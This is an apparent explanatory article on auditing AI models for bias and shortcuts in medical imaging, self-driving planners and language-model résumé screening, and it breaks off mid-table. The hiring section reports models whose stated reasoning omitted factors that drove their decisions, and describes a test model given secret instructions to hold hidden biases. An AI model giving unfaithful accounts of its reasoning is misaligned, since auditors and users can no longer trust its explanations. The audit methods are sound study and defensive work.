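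The models wrongly called some groups healthy more often and wrongly called those same groups ill less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would have raised both kinds of error. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern in a newer type of model. A shift in a group's scores produces this pattern even when the model ranks patients equally well within each group. Glocker and colleagues found similar AUROCs across racial groups in their own models and concluded that the models mostly performed differently on each group, not better or worse.

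### A comparison of 117 models

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether this holds generally. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on the frozen features from each of nine publicly available encoders (networks that turn an image into features), which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for everyone, set to detect 80% of the positive cases in a validation set. They then compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest values of each measure.

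Even if a model treats all groups alike, there will be some gap between the highest and lowest groups, because each group contains a limited number of patients. To estimate the gap expected by chance, the researchers redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together because images of the same person resemble each other. When they shuffled race among the patients, so that no real difference existed, they still found a difference in false positive rates 52% of the time with a test that treated every image as independent, compared with 5% of the time with their own method.

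| Significant racial differences | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| In AUROC | 0 of 117 models | 0 of 117 models |
| In sensitivity | 0 of 117 models | 0 of 117 models |
| In false positive rate | 107 of 117 models | 54 of 117 models |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points (4 expected by chance) | 6 points (3 expected by chance) |

A false positive is a healthy patient whom the model classifies as ill. In Boston, the groups with fewer false positives usually had more missed disease, as would be expected from a shift in scores. The models classified a median of 28% of healthy white patients under 40 as ill, compared with 13% of healthy Hispanic patients of the same age. But they also detected disease in 70% of the white patients who had it, compared with only 50% of the Hispanic patients who had it. At Stanford, the link between false positives and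 missed disease was much weaker.

When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients in the test came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

Finding no significant differences in AUROC doesn't show that the groups' AUROCs were equal. In Boston the median difference was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, so a moderate difference in ranking could have gone unnoticed. Chance alone would have produced a median difference of 0.046. This suggests that much of the racial gap in AUROC that Kim and colleagues measured at the same hospital is noise from the smaller groups. They too found that the groups' average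 AUROCs were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767.

### What can shift the scores

A shift in scores doesn't prove that a model uses race. At least two other causes can raise a group's false positive rate. One is case mix, meaning that the patients in one group are older, have more other illnesses or are more often X-rayed in bed. The other is label errors, where the hospital's records say that a patient is healthy and the X-ray shows disease. The following figures extend the earlier example, again with a threshold of 1:

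| What is different about group B | False positive rate | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| The model adds 0.5 to every score because of race | 31% | 93% | 0.92 |
| Half the patients, sick or healthy, have another condition that adds 1 to the score | 33% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 10% of the patients recorded as healthy have the disease | 23% | 84% | 0.88 |

In the last two rows, the model would give the same score to two identical X-rays from different groups. AUROC falls by 0.02 and 0.04, which is too little for the tests at Boston or Stanford to detect reliably. Simple label errors like these leave sensitivity unchanged, so they alone can't explain why the two rates tended to rise together in Boston.

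Lotfinia and colleagues say their results don't identify the cause of the racial difference in false positive rates, but they did narrow it down. When they compared patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray beam direction, the average difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. Age and beam direction therefore can't explain all of it, but severity and other illnesses still might.

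They also repeated the experiment with an untrained encoder that had random weights. The difference in false positive rates was significant for all 13 findings, with a median of 9.3 points, almost the same as for the public encoders (9.2). Training new encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group didn't reduce the difference either (9.6). The shift therefore doesn't depend on anything an encoder learns. The final classifiers could still be using race, because the researchers trained them on real diagnoses, and Glocker and colleagues had found that even random features carry some information about race.

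Glocker's team tried to separate the causes in two ways. First, they tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients, and the shifts stayed largely the same. They took this as a sign that the shifts came from the test patients and not from a bias the model had learned. But in both hospitals' data, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have no recorded disease and less likely to have an effusion. Two models that had each learned to use race would therefore have shifted the scores in the same direction.

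Second, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. On the Stanford data, the rate at which the model wrongly called Black patients healthy fell from 23% to 20%, the same as for everyone else. On the Boston data, it fell from 25% to 21%. Differences in age and disease rates therefore probably explain most of the underdiagnosis gap in these models. They don't explain the gap for effusions, because after resampling the Stanford model still detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in white patients.

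Resampling can't correct errors in the labels. The datasets take their diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and doctors may miss disease more often in some groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker pointed out in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that a random split gives the test data the same bias as the training data. A model that had learned from the doctors to miss disease in one group might therefore show no disparity.

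### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response to three further tests:

| Test | If the model uses race | If the case mix differs | If the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read the X-rays again without knowing the patient's race or the model's score | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Compare patients with the same age, beam direction, other illnesses and severity | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
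| Retrain the model to encode race less strongly | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |

The new readings should come first because the other two tests also rely on the labels. They should include patients the model classified as healthy as well as its apparent false positives, since rereading only the false positives would reveal only the errors where the label was wrong and the model was right. If the disease is hard to see on an X-ray, a CT scan or the patient's later diagnosis would be a better standard than a second opinion on the same image.

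The last test is shortcut testing, with the racial gap in false positive rates as the measure of unfairness. Brown and colleagues found a hint of reliance on race in diagnosing cardiomegaly, but they did not match patients on age or other illnesses, and the Black patients in their data were on average several years younger than the white patients. Hiding race may also remove information about an illness that is more common in one group, so the auditor should run the retrained models on the matched patients with the corrected labels. If the gap has several causes, each test will close only part of it.

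The cause matters because the obvious remedy, a separate threshold for each group, can do harm. If 10% of the group B patients recorded as healthy have the disease, raising that group's threshold from 1 to about 1.32 would bring its measured false positive rate down to group A's 16%. But the model would then detect only 75% of the sick patients in group B, down from 84%.

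## Driving: testing what a planner reacts to

A street scene contains separate objects, so an auditor can remove one from what a driving model perceives and see whether the planned path changes. An auditor can't delete a patient's age from an X-ray this easily, because it shows throughout the image. In driving, the harder task is deciding which reactions are wrong. The planner, the part of the model that chooses the path, should react to the car ahead and ignore a mailbox, but many cases are less clear.

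### Why a planner copies correlations

Developers often train planners by behavioural cloning. They record what human drivers saw and did, and train the planner to match their actions. The recordings show that a driver braked but not why, so the planner can learn to brake in response to cues that regularly accompany braking but don't cause it.

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but only one can see the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on, while the other learns to brake for pedestrians.

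Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A model that brakes whenever the brake light is on will be wrong in only two of the 600 frames, when the driver starts braking and when the driver releases the brake, so it is 99.7% accurate on the recording. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked. Testing on more recordings would not expose the fault, because a human controls the light in all of them and the distribution shift begins only when the model's own actions determine what it sees next.

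To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol showing the player's previous move to the screens of several video games. In Pong, networks given the symbol predicted an expert's recorded moves better but scored worse when they played. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game GTA V. Networks given the car's past path predicted the human driver better than networks without it, but they covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which the model repeats its last action because drivers usually repeat theirs.

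De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as the remedy. With n possible inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations that might be the real causes of the driver's actions. They train one network that can work with any combination, then choose between combinations by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by testing how well the network drives with each one. In the dashboard example, someone could switch the light on and off and watch whether the human driver responds.

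### Planning with the cameras off

For years, the usual way of scoring planners hid such shortcuts. Researchers ran them on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that cars drive straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. A small network given the car's speed, acceleration, heading and driving command, but no images, had an average error of 0.35 metres. VAD, a leading planner of the time that also used cameras, had an average error of 0.37 metres.

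They then altered VAD's inputs:

| Input to VAD | Average path error | Collision rate with obstacles | Collision rate with kerbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything. Its path error rose by only 9 centimetres, but its collisions with obstacles rose by nearly two thirds and its collisions with kerbs by half, so the cameras did matter for safety. The speed results are weaker evidence against the planner than they seem, because a car travelling at half the speed should plan to cover less ground.

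Two years later, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) still described planners that "drive by inertia". They proposed a design in which one branch interprets the scene without information about the car's own motion.

A planner can also learn shortcuts from the scene. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, it may learn to slow down for intersections instead of for braking cars, according to *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It could then slow at an empty intersection and react late to a braking car elsewhere. Their remedy involves retraining the planner from scratch, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

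### Removing one object at a time

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, propose an audit that needs no retraining. It works on planners trained as one network that still keep a separate set of numbers for each object they perceive. The auditor blanks out one object's numbers, reruns the planning step and measures how far the planned path moves. A network that maps pixels directly to steering has no separate numbers for each object, so the auditor would have to edit the images instead.

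The audit combines two quantities:

influence = path shift when the object is removed ÷ largest such shift in the scene

relevance = detection confidence × (path overlap or urgency, whichever is larger) × class weight

Path overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the space the car could drive through. Urgency is 1 minus the time to collision divided by a chosen maximum time, with a floor of 0. The class weight is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The suspicion score is then

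score = influence × (1 − relevance)

The full formula also raises the score of objects whose influence varies with conditions such as weather and time of day, but an audit of single frames can't measure that. The audit flags any object that scores above 0.5. An object with a relevance of 0.6 or more scores zero, which keeps the audit from flagging objects that plainly matter.

Here is the calculation with invented figures for a car ahead and a building facade that the planner has come to associate with braking:

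| | Car ahead | Building facade |
|---|---|---|
| Path shift when removed | 4 m | 3 m |
| Influence | 4 / 4 = 1 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| Detection confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Path overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Urgency | 0.4 | 0 |
| Class weight | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.90 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Score | 0 (0.05 before the protection rule) | 0.75, flagged |

Both objects would look suspicious if judged only by their influence on the planner. The estimate of relevance separates them, and it is an outside standard because it comes from geometry and speed, not from what tended to accompany braking in the training data.

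The audit can only test objects that the planner's detector reports. Driving detectors don't normally report buildings, so the audit would usually miss the facade, which Guo and colleagues give as an example of a shortcut. The formula also measures influence relative to the largest path shift in the scene, so if nothing relevant is nearby, the most influential irrelevant object scores close to 1 even if it moves the path by only a centimetre. An auditor should therefore report the shift in metres as well.

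### Constructed scenes and a real planner

Real recordings don't include a list of the planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two deliberate faults. The planner braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunny weather. They compared methods by precision (the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts), recall (the share of shortcuts that the method flagged) and F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

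| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET's score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation of influence between weather conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Flagging everything that affects the planner would include the car ahead as well as the mailbox, while flagging everything irrelevant to driving would include every roadside tree, even those that have no effect on the planner. Comparing the planner's behavior across weather conditions misses the mailbox, because the planner brakes for it in all of them. It also wrongly flags pedestrians, because the planner is more careful around them at night, as it should be.

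The F1 of 0.92 shows that the formula finds shortcuts when geometry is enough to identify them, but not that geometry is the right standard, since the researchers classed the mailboxes and billboards as irrelevant on much the same grounds as the formula does. When the planner relied only weakly on its shortcuts, F1 fell to 0.61.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected objects. On a relative scale, removing a physically relevant object changed the path by 0.046 on average, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The ratio is about 9.5, so the planner mostly reacts to the right things. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because it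 sets the largest effect among dozens of irrelevant objects against the average effect of a relevant one.

Hiding the flagged objects from SparseDrive raised its path error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take these small changes as further evidence that path error can't reveal reliance on shortcuts, and the blank-camera experiment supports this view. But since both figures got worse, the planner may have been getting useful information from some of the hidden objects.

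### A test that the repair always passes

Hiding flagged objects is a repair, and the auditor needs to check whether it worked. Deleting every low-relevance object and seeing whether the path still moves can't show this, because the repair has already hidden those objects. Suppose a scene contains a car ahead, three trees and a mailbox, and the repair hides everything with relevance below 0.2, which means the trees and the mailbox. Deleting those four objects can't move the path, so the planner gets a perfect stability score of 1.00. It would get the same score if one of the four were a child that the relevance formula had wrongly scored below 0.2.

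Guo and colleagues found this when a repair that hid every object of low relevance scored 1.00 on all four versions of their artificial planner. The repair hid 67% of all objects, and the planner had never relied on 72% of the hidden ones.

Their better check adds a new irrelevant object to the scene and compares the repaired planner's path with and without it. Hiding only the objects that CADET flagged, 13% of the total, raised stability on this check from 0.82 to 0.97, so the repair also works on objects that weren't there during the original audit. But the researchers still assume that the new objects don't matter, because they place each one well clear of the car's path. For SparseDrive they had no independent list of irrelevant objects, so they had to use the flawed check. Stability rose from 0.887 to 0.896, which they say overstates the true effect.

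An auditor can avoid the trap by having people who don't know the repair rule decide which objects in a set of recordings should affect the car. The repair can then fail, and the failures will show where the rule is wrong.

### A ball between parked cars

A ball rolls out from between two parked cars. It can't hurt anyone in the vehicle, but a good driver brakes because a child may be running after it. CADET's formula can go wrong here in several ways:

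- The detector may have no category for balls, in which case the audit never tests the planner's reaction.
- If the ball rolls into the lane, the result depends on its class weight. With a weight of 0.1, because balls are harmless, its relevance is at most 0.1. If it is also the strongest influence on the path, it scores at least 0.9, and the repair hides it from the planner. A weight of 1 would protect the ball, but the same reasoning would protect a plastic bag blowing across the road.
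- If the ball stops at the kerb, its path overlap and urgency are both zero, so its relevance is zero whatever the weight. Slowing down is still right.

The formula tests whether an object can itself affect the car, but the ball matters because it is evidence of a child the sensors can't see. The building facade could matter for a similar reason, since it might belong to a school.

This mistake is especially likely with tacit cues. Suppose a planner slows beside certain parked vans because of a faint shadow underneath, cast by the feet of someone about to step out, and no engineer has noticed the pattern. The audit would attribute the slowing to the van, a stationary object outside the car's path, and flag the reaction as illegitimate. Applying a strictly physical standard would then remove a legitimate cue that might save a life.

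The experiment that de Haan and colleagues suggest for the dashboard light gives a better answer for the ball. If someone rolls a ball into the road, human drivers brake, so the ball is a real cause of their braking and the planner may respond to it too. But by this standard, the planner may copy every response that human drivers have, including those that come from prejudice.

A better approach keeps the physical standard and applies it to the hidden hazard. Before testing, the auditor writes down what the hazard is and how it could reach the car. For the ball, the hazard is a child who could run through the gap between the parked cars. The auditor can then change the scene and check whether the planner's reaction follows the hazard:

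| Change to the scene | What the planner should do if it treats the ball as a sign of a child |
|---|---|
| A fence closes the gap between the cars | Brake less |
| The parked cars are gone and the pavement is visibly empty | Brake less |
| A plastic bag replaces the ball | Brake less |
| The ball appears much further ahead | Brake more gently |

The auditor doesn't know what to change about the van, but can still take recordings of parked vans from cities outside the training data and check whether people step out more often from behind the vans that make the planner slow down. If they do, the planner is reacting to a real sign of danger, even if nobody can say what it is. Pierson and colleagues used similar reasoning in their knee study when they checked the network's score against patients' pain at new sites.

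Developers should therefore investigate a flag from CADET before deciding whether to hide the object from the planner. Braking for a harmless mailbox causes delay and perhaps a rear-end collision, but ignoring the ball could kill a child.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Some driving models are vision-language models, which take in images or video and produce text. They can describe a scene and explain their decisions in words, so an auditor might hope to ask why the car braked. Developers have also trained them to reason about counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had waited, hoping to teach them what causes accidents.

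Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained two versions of each of five small open models on videos of accidents and ordinary driving. One version wrote out a counterfactual question and answer before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going, and the other chose without that step. They then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background in the video just before a collision. A model that bases its decision on the cause of the accident should change that decision mainly when the object that caused it is masked.

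| Model | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without counterfactuals | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with counterfactuals | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, without counterfactuals | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, with counterfactuals | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |
| InternVL2-2B, without counterfactuals | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
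| InternVL2-2B, with counterfactuals | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

Each figure is the share of decisions that changed. Even InternVL2-2B, the most selective model, responded only slightly more to the cause than to anything else. Oh and Lee report that people, by contrast, changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared. They also trained two models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, but neither became selective.

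Counterfactual training mostly made the models more cautious. On ordinary videos with no accident, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with this training and 25% without it. In an evaluation that used only videos of accidents, this caution could look like a better understanding of danger.

The models had between 1 and 7 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones now available. Another model wrote the training material, and human checkers found serious errors or invented details in 14 of 100 samples. Masking a patch of background changed more than a third of the decisions in the table, which suggests that the models were unstable in general. An auditor repeating the experiment should also run each unaltered video twice to see how often the decision changes when the video is the same.

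Tang, Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model made its decision, a problem that also affects language models used in hiring. An explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If the model's explanation is that it braked for a ball, the auditor can remove the ball and check whether the model still brakes.

### Which pedestrians the car detects

An audit that removes detected objects can't reveal anything about a person the detector missed, so researchers have separately tested whether detectors miss some groups of people more often than others.

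The evidence is clearest for children. Earlier studies summarised in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which tested eight detectors on four datasets, also found its strongest bias against children. Differences between the sexes are smaller. One earlier study put the miss rate 1.19% higher for women, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* found significant differences at night.

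The results for skin tone are inconsistent. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light, while *Bias Behind the Wheel* found balanced performance overall. Both findings could be right if the gap appears mainly in low light. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) found that skin tone and body size affected one widely used detector, depending on who else was in the scene.

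Raw comparisons between groups can mislead because the groups may differ in other ways that affect detection. Children take up less of the image than adults at the same distance. In images of nearly 195,000 pedestrians in European cities, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors had more trouble with people seen from the side, as they usually are when crossing in front of a car. If one group appears from the side more often in a dataset, the detector will miss that group more often, even if it ignores everything else about the group.

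Pathiraja and colleagues addressed this by adding simulated pedestrians to their study of real photographs. In a simulator, an auditor can run a matched-input test by changing a person's skin tone while keeping the pose, distance and fog the same. The outside standard is also simple here, because a car should detect children even though a difference in body size may explain why its detector misses them.

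### Which pedestrians the car yields to

A self-driving car can detect two people equally well and still respond to them differently. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Goddard, Kahn and Adkins had three Black and three white men try to cross at a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. Twice as many cars passed the Black men before one yielded, and the Black men waited 32% longer. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only six pedestrians in one city, but recordings of such drivers would contain the same pattern.

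Behavioural cloning could widen the difference. Suppose drivers yield to 60% of white pedestrians and 40% of Black pedestrians in otherwise identical situations, and the planner can infer race from the image. If it always chooses the most likely human action, it will yield to every white pedestrian and no Black pedestrians.

The audits described above would not catch this. A pedestrian on a crossing has high relevance, so CADET sets the suspicion score to zero. CADET also looks for objects with too much influence, while here some people may have too little. A planner that copied this discrimination would even pass De Haan's experiment, because the pedestrian's race is a true cause of what the human drivers do.

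A planner could plausibly inherit this bias, but none of the studies discussed here shows whether any does. The work on pedestrian detection doesn't cover what the car decides to do next, and the SparseDrive audit didn't vary pedestrians' appearance. Xing, Hua and colleagues (2024) found in *AUTOTRUST* that six vision-language models struggled to make unbiased decisions, but they tested the models with questions about driving scenes and didn't examine planned paths.

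An auditor could test whether a planner reacts to skin tone by simulating the same pedestrian at the same crossing many times, changing only skin tone and keeping clothes, movement and timing identical. The auditor would record whether the car yields and how early it begins to brake. If the true yielding rates were 90% for one group and 85% for the other, the auditor would need about 680 separate crossings per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing crossings that differ only in skin tone should reduce that number.

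If a gap appears, the auditor should compare crossings in which the model detected the pedestrian at the same moment and with the same confidence. The gap probably comes from the detector if it disappears in this comparison, and from the planner if it remains. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, because the planner may have learned to recognise race from details of real footage that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

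## Hiring: changing one detail at a time

In 2018, the public learned that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) write in *No Thoughts Just AI* that the case eventually led to widespread interest in preventing such bias. An auditor could have exposed the fault without looking inside the model by submitting the same résumé twice, once with a women's college and once with a comparable mixed one, and comparing the scores. This is a matched-input test, like simulating the same pedestrian with a different skin tone, but a résumé is much easier to edit than a street scene.

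Researchers tested human employers this way long before they tested models. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Between 2019 and 2021 Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), they found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so these experiments mostly compare averages across different applications. A language model can read each version without remembering the other, so an auditor can compare its responses to two versions of the same résumé.

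### Choosing pairs and counting flips

Suppose an auditor gives 1,000 résumés to a screening model twice, once with a name common among Black Americans and once with a name common among white Americans:

| | Accepted with the white-associated name | Rejected with the white-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted with the Black-associated name** | 400 | 60 |
| **Rejected with the Black-associated name** | 30 | 510 |

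The name made no difference to 910 of the résumés. Among the other 90, the Black-associated name did better 60 times and worse 30 times, for a net difference of 3 percentage points in the interview rate. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of flip:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

If names had no effect, a value this large would occur about 0.16% of the time. If the auditor had used a different set of résumés for each name and found the same interview rates, 46% and 43%, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about 18% of the time, because résumés differ in so many other ways.

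For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs that flip / (difference in interview rates)²

If 9% of pairs flip and the true difference is 3 points, the auditor needs 785 pairs. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 4,300 résumés for each name.

The résumés should be close to the model's threshold, since a model that accepts or rejects everyone never changes its decision when a name is swapped. The auditor should also use several names for each group, because any one name may suggest an age or a social class as well as a race. Wilson and colleagues chose names that people had rated as typical of each group, and added memberships such as a Black student union because names alone can be ambiguous. Swapping one white-associated name for another also helps, because it shows how often the model changes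 its decision even when the suggested race stays the same.

If the model compares two candidates, their order matters too. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 language models choose between pairs of résumés, and they picked the one listed first 63.5% of the time. If the woman had always been listed first, this bias would have looked like a strong preference for women. Rozado showed each pair twice with the names swapped, so that each sex came first equally often.

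Testing many cues also makes false alarms more likely. An audit of 50 harmless cues at the 5% level has a 92% chance of flagging at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 cues would have to reach 0.1%, and the example above would need about 1,700 pairs instead of 785. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the results from most to least significant and relaxes the threshold with each rank. With 50 cues, the top result must still reach 0.1%, but the tenth needs only 1%. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an auditor who is deciding what to investigate further, while Bonferroni is better when a single flag could lead to an accusation.

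### Realistic prompts and unstated reasons

Language models can pass a simple version of this test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés to signal race and sex, then had models decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts gave little other context, the models showed almost no bias, as in earlier research.

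Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Details about Meta widened the gap between Black and white candidates from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

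Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The racial gaps in those three models disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For the top-10% test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed all the phrases from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the bias. Because small changes can matter so much, an auditor should test the exact prompt the employer uses, with the real job advertisement. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so even their realistic version was simpler than actual screening.

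The researchers also removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The open models they tested favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also conveys prestige and academic focus, so changing it isolates race less well than changing a name does. The best evidence that the models were responding to race is that the gap shrank when the researchers edited internal features linked to race, which they had located using names in a separate dataset.

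Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, but found no mention of race or sex. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't mention either attribute for any of them. Some of those flips may have been random, in which case the explanations omitted nothing. But chance can't easily explain why the flips mostly favoured the same groups, so at least some of the explanations left out a factor that affected the decision.

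### Studies that point in opposite directions

Other researchers have found that language models favour women and minorities. The 22 models Rozado tested chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a study by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues in which 11 models rated women and minorities slightly higher than white men with the same résumés and interview transcripts.

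In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. On average across 18 models, the versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men did best, while those suggesting Malay and Indian women were usually near the bottom. Wilson and colleagues also found a preference for white candidates in the simulated résumé screening they ran to design their experiment.

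| Study | How the résumé signalled group | Type of model and task | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names and pronouns, or a college | Chat models decide whether to interview | Black and female candidates |
| Rozado | First names | Chat models choose one of two candidates | Women |
| Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative | Names and pronouns | Chat models rate each candidate | Women and minorities, slightly |
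| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | Chat models compare or score candidates | Chinese and Caucasian men |
| Wilson and colleagues' simulation | Names and memberships | Embedding models rank résumés by similarity to the job description | White men over Black, Asian and Hispanic men |

The type of model probably explains part of the disagreement. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the screening software ranks résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Chat models get further training on how to behave, often including how to avoid discrimination. The Wharton summary suggests that this training may have overcorrected them, but none of these studies traced the bias to its source.

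The kind of signal may also matter. Swapping a Black-associated name for a white one is a familiar test for discrimination, and developers may have trained their models to handle it. A list of hobbies is less likely to trigger the same caution. Karvonen and Marks's study and Tan and colleagues' Singapore study both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B, but each of these models was among the least affected in one of the Singapore study's two tasks. The difference between the studies' results could therefore come from the other models or from the Singaporean setting.

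The size of the gap depends on the task. When Rozado's models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, and it was not significant for any single model. When a model has to choose between two nearly equal candidates, even a tiny preference decides the choice. An employer who ranks applicants and interviews the top few may therefore see a larger disparity than one who interviews everyone above a fixed score.

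Newer models have replaced many of the ones in these studies, so the results are a poor guide to what an employer's current tool will do. The audit should look for gaps in either direction, since Title VII also protects white and male applicants.

### An automated search for cues

All of these tests need someone to choose a cue in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. They look for cues that change a model's decisions but that it rarely gives as a reason. Their search needs only permission to submit inputs and read the answers, and for hiring it used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions:

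1. Sort the résumés into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes cues that might affect the decision, without seeing how the audited model responded to them.
2. For each cue, write instructions for adding it to a résumé and for removing it. Another language model uses them to make two versions of each résumé. A further check discards cues whose edits would change something else as well.
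3. Have the audited model explain its decisions on the original résumés. Drop any cue that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
4. Submit both versions of about 200 résumés, then keep doubling the number. Apply McNemar's test to the decisions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of cues.
5. At each stage, read the explanations for the pairs where the decision flipped, and drop the cue if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.

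Checking the results at every stage makes false alarms more likely, so the search requires much stronger evidence early on. If the significance threshold is 0.1% once the search has used all the résumés, it is about 3 in a million at the halfway point. The search also drops cues that are unlikely to become significant. Together these rules reduce the computation by about a third.

To check that the search works, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret instructions to favour or penalise particular cues. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and always got their direction right. When the instructions told the model to state its bias openly, the search correctly dropped all 40 cues.

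They then tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions:

| Cue | Task | Effect on acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
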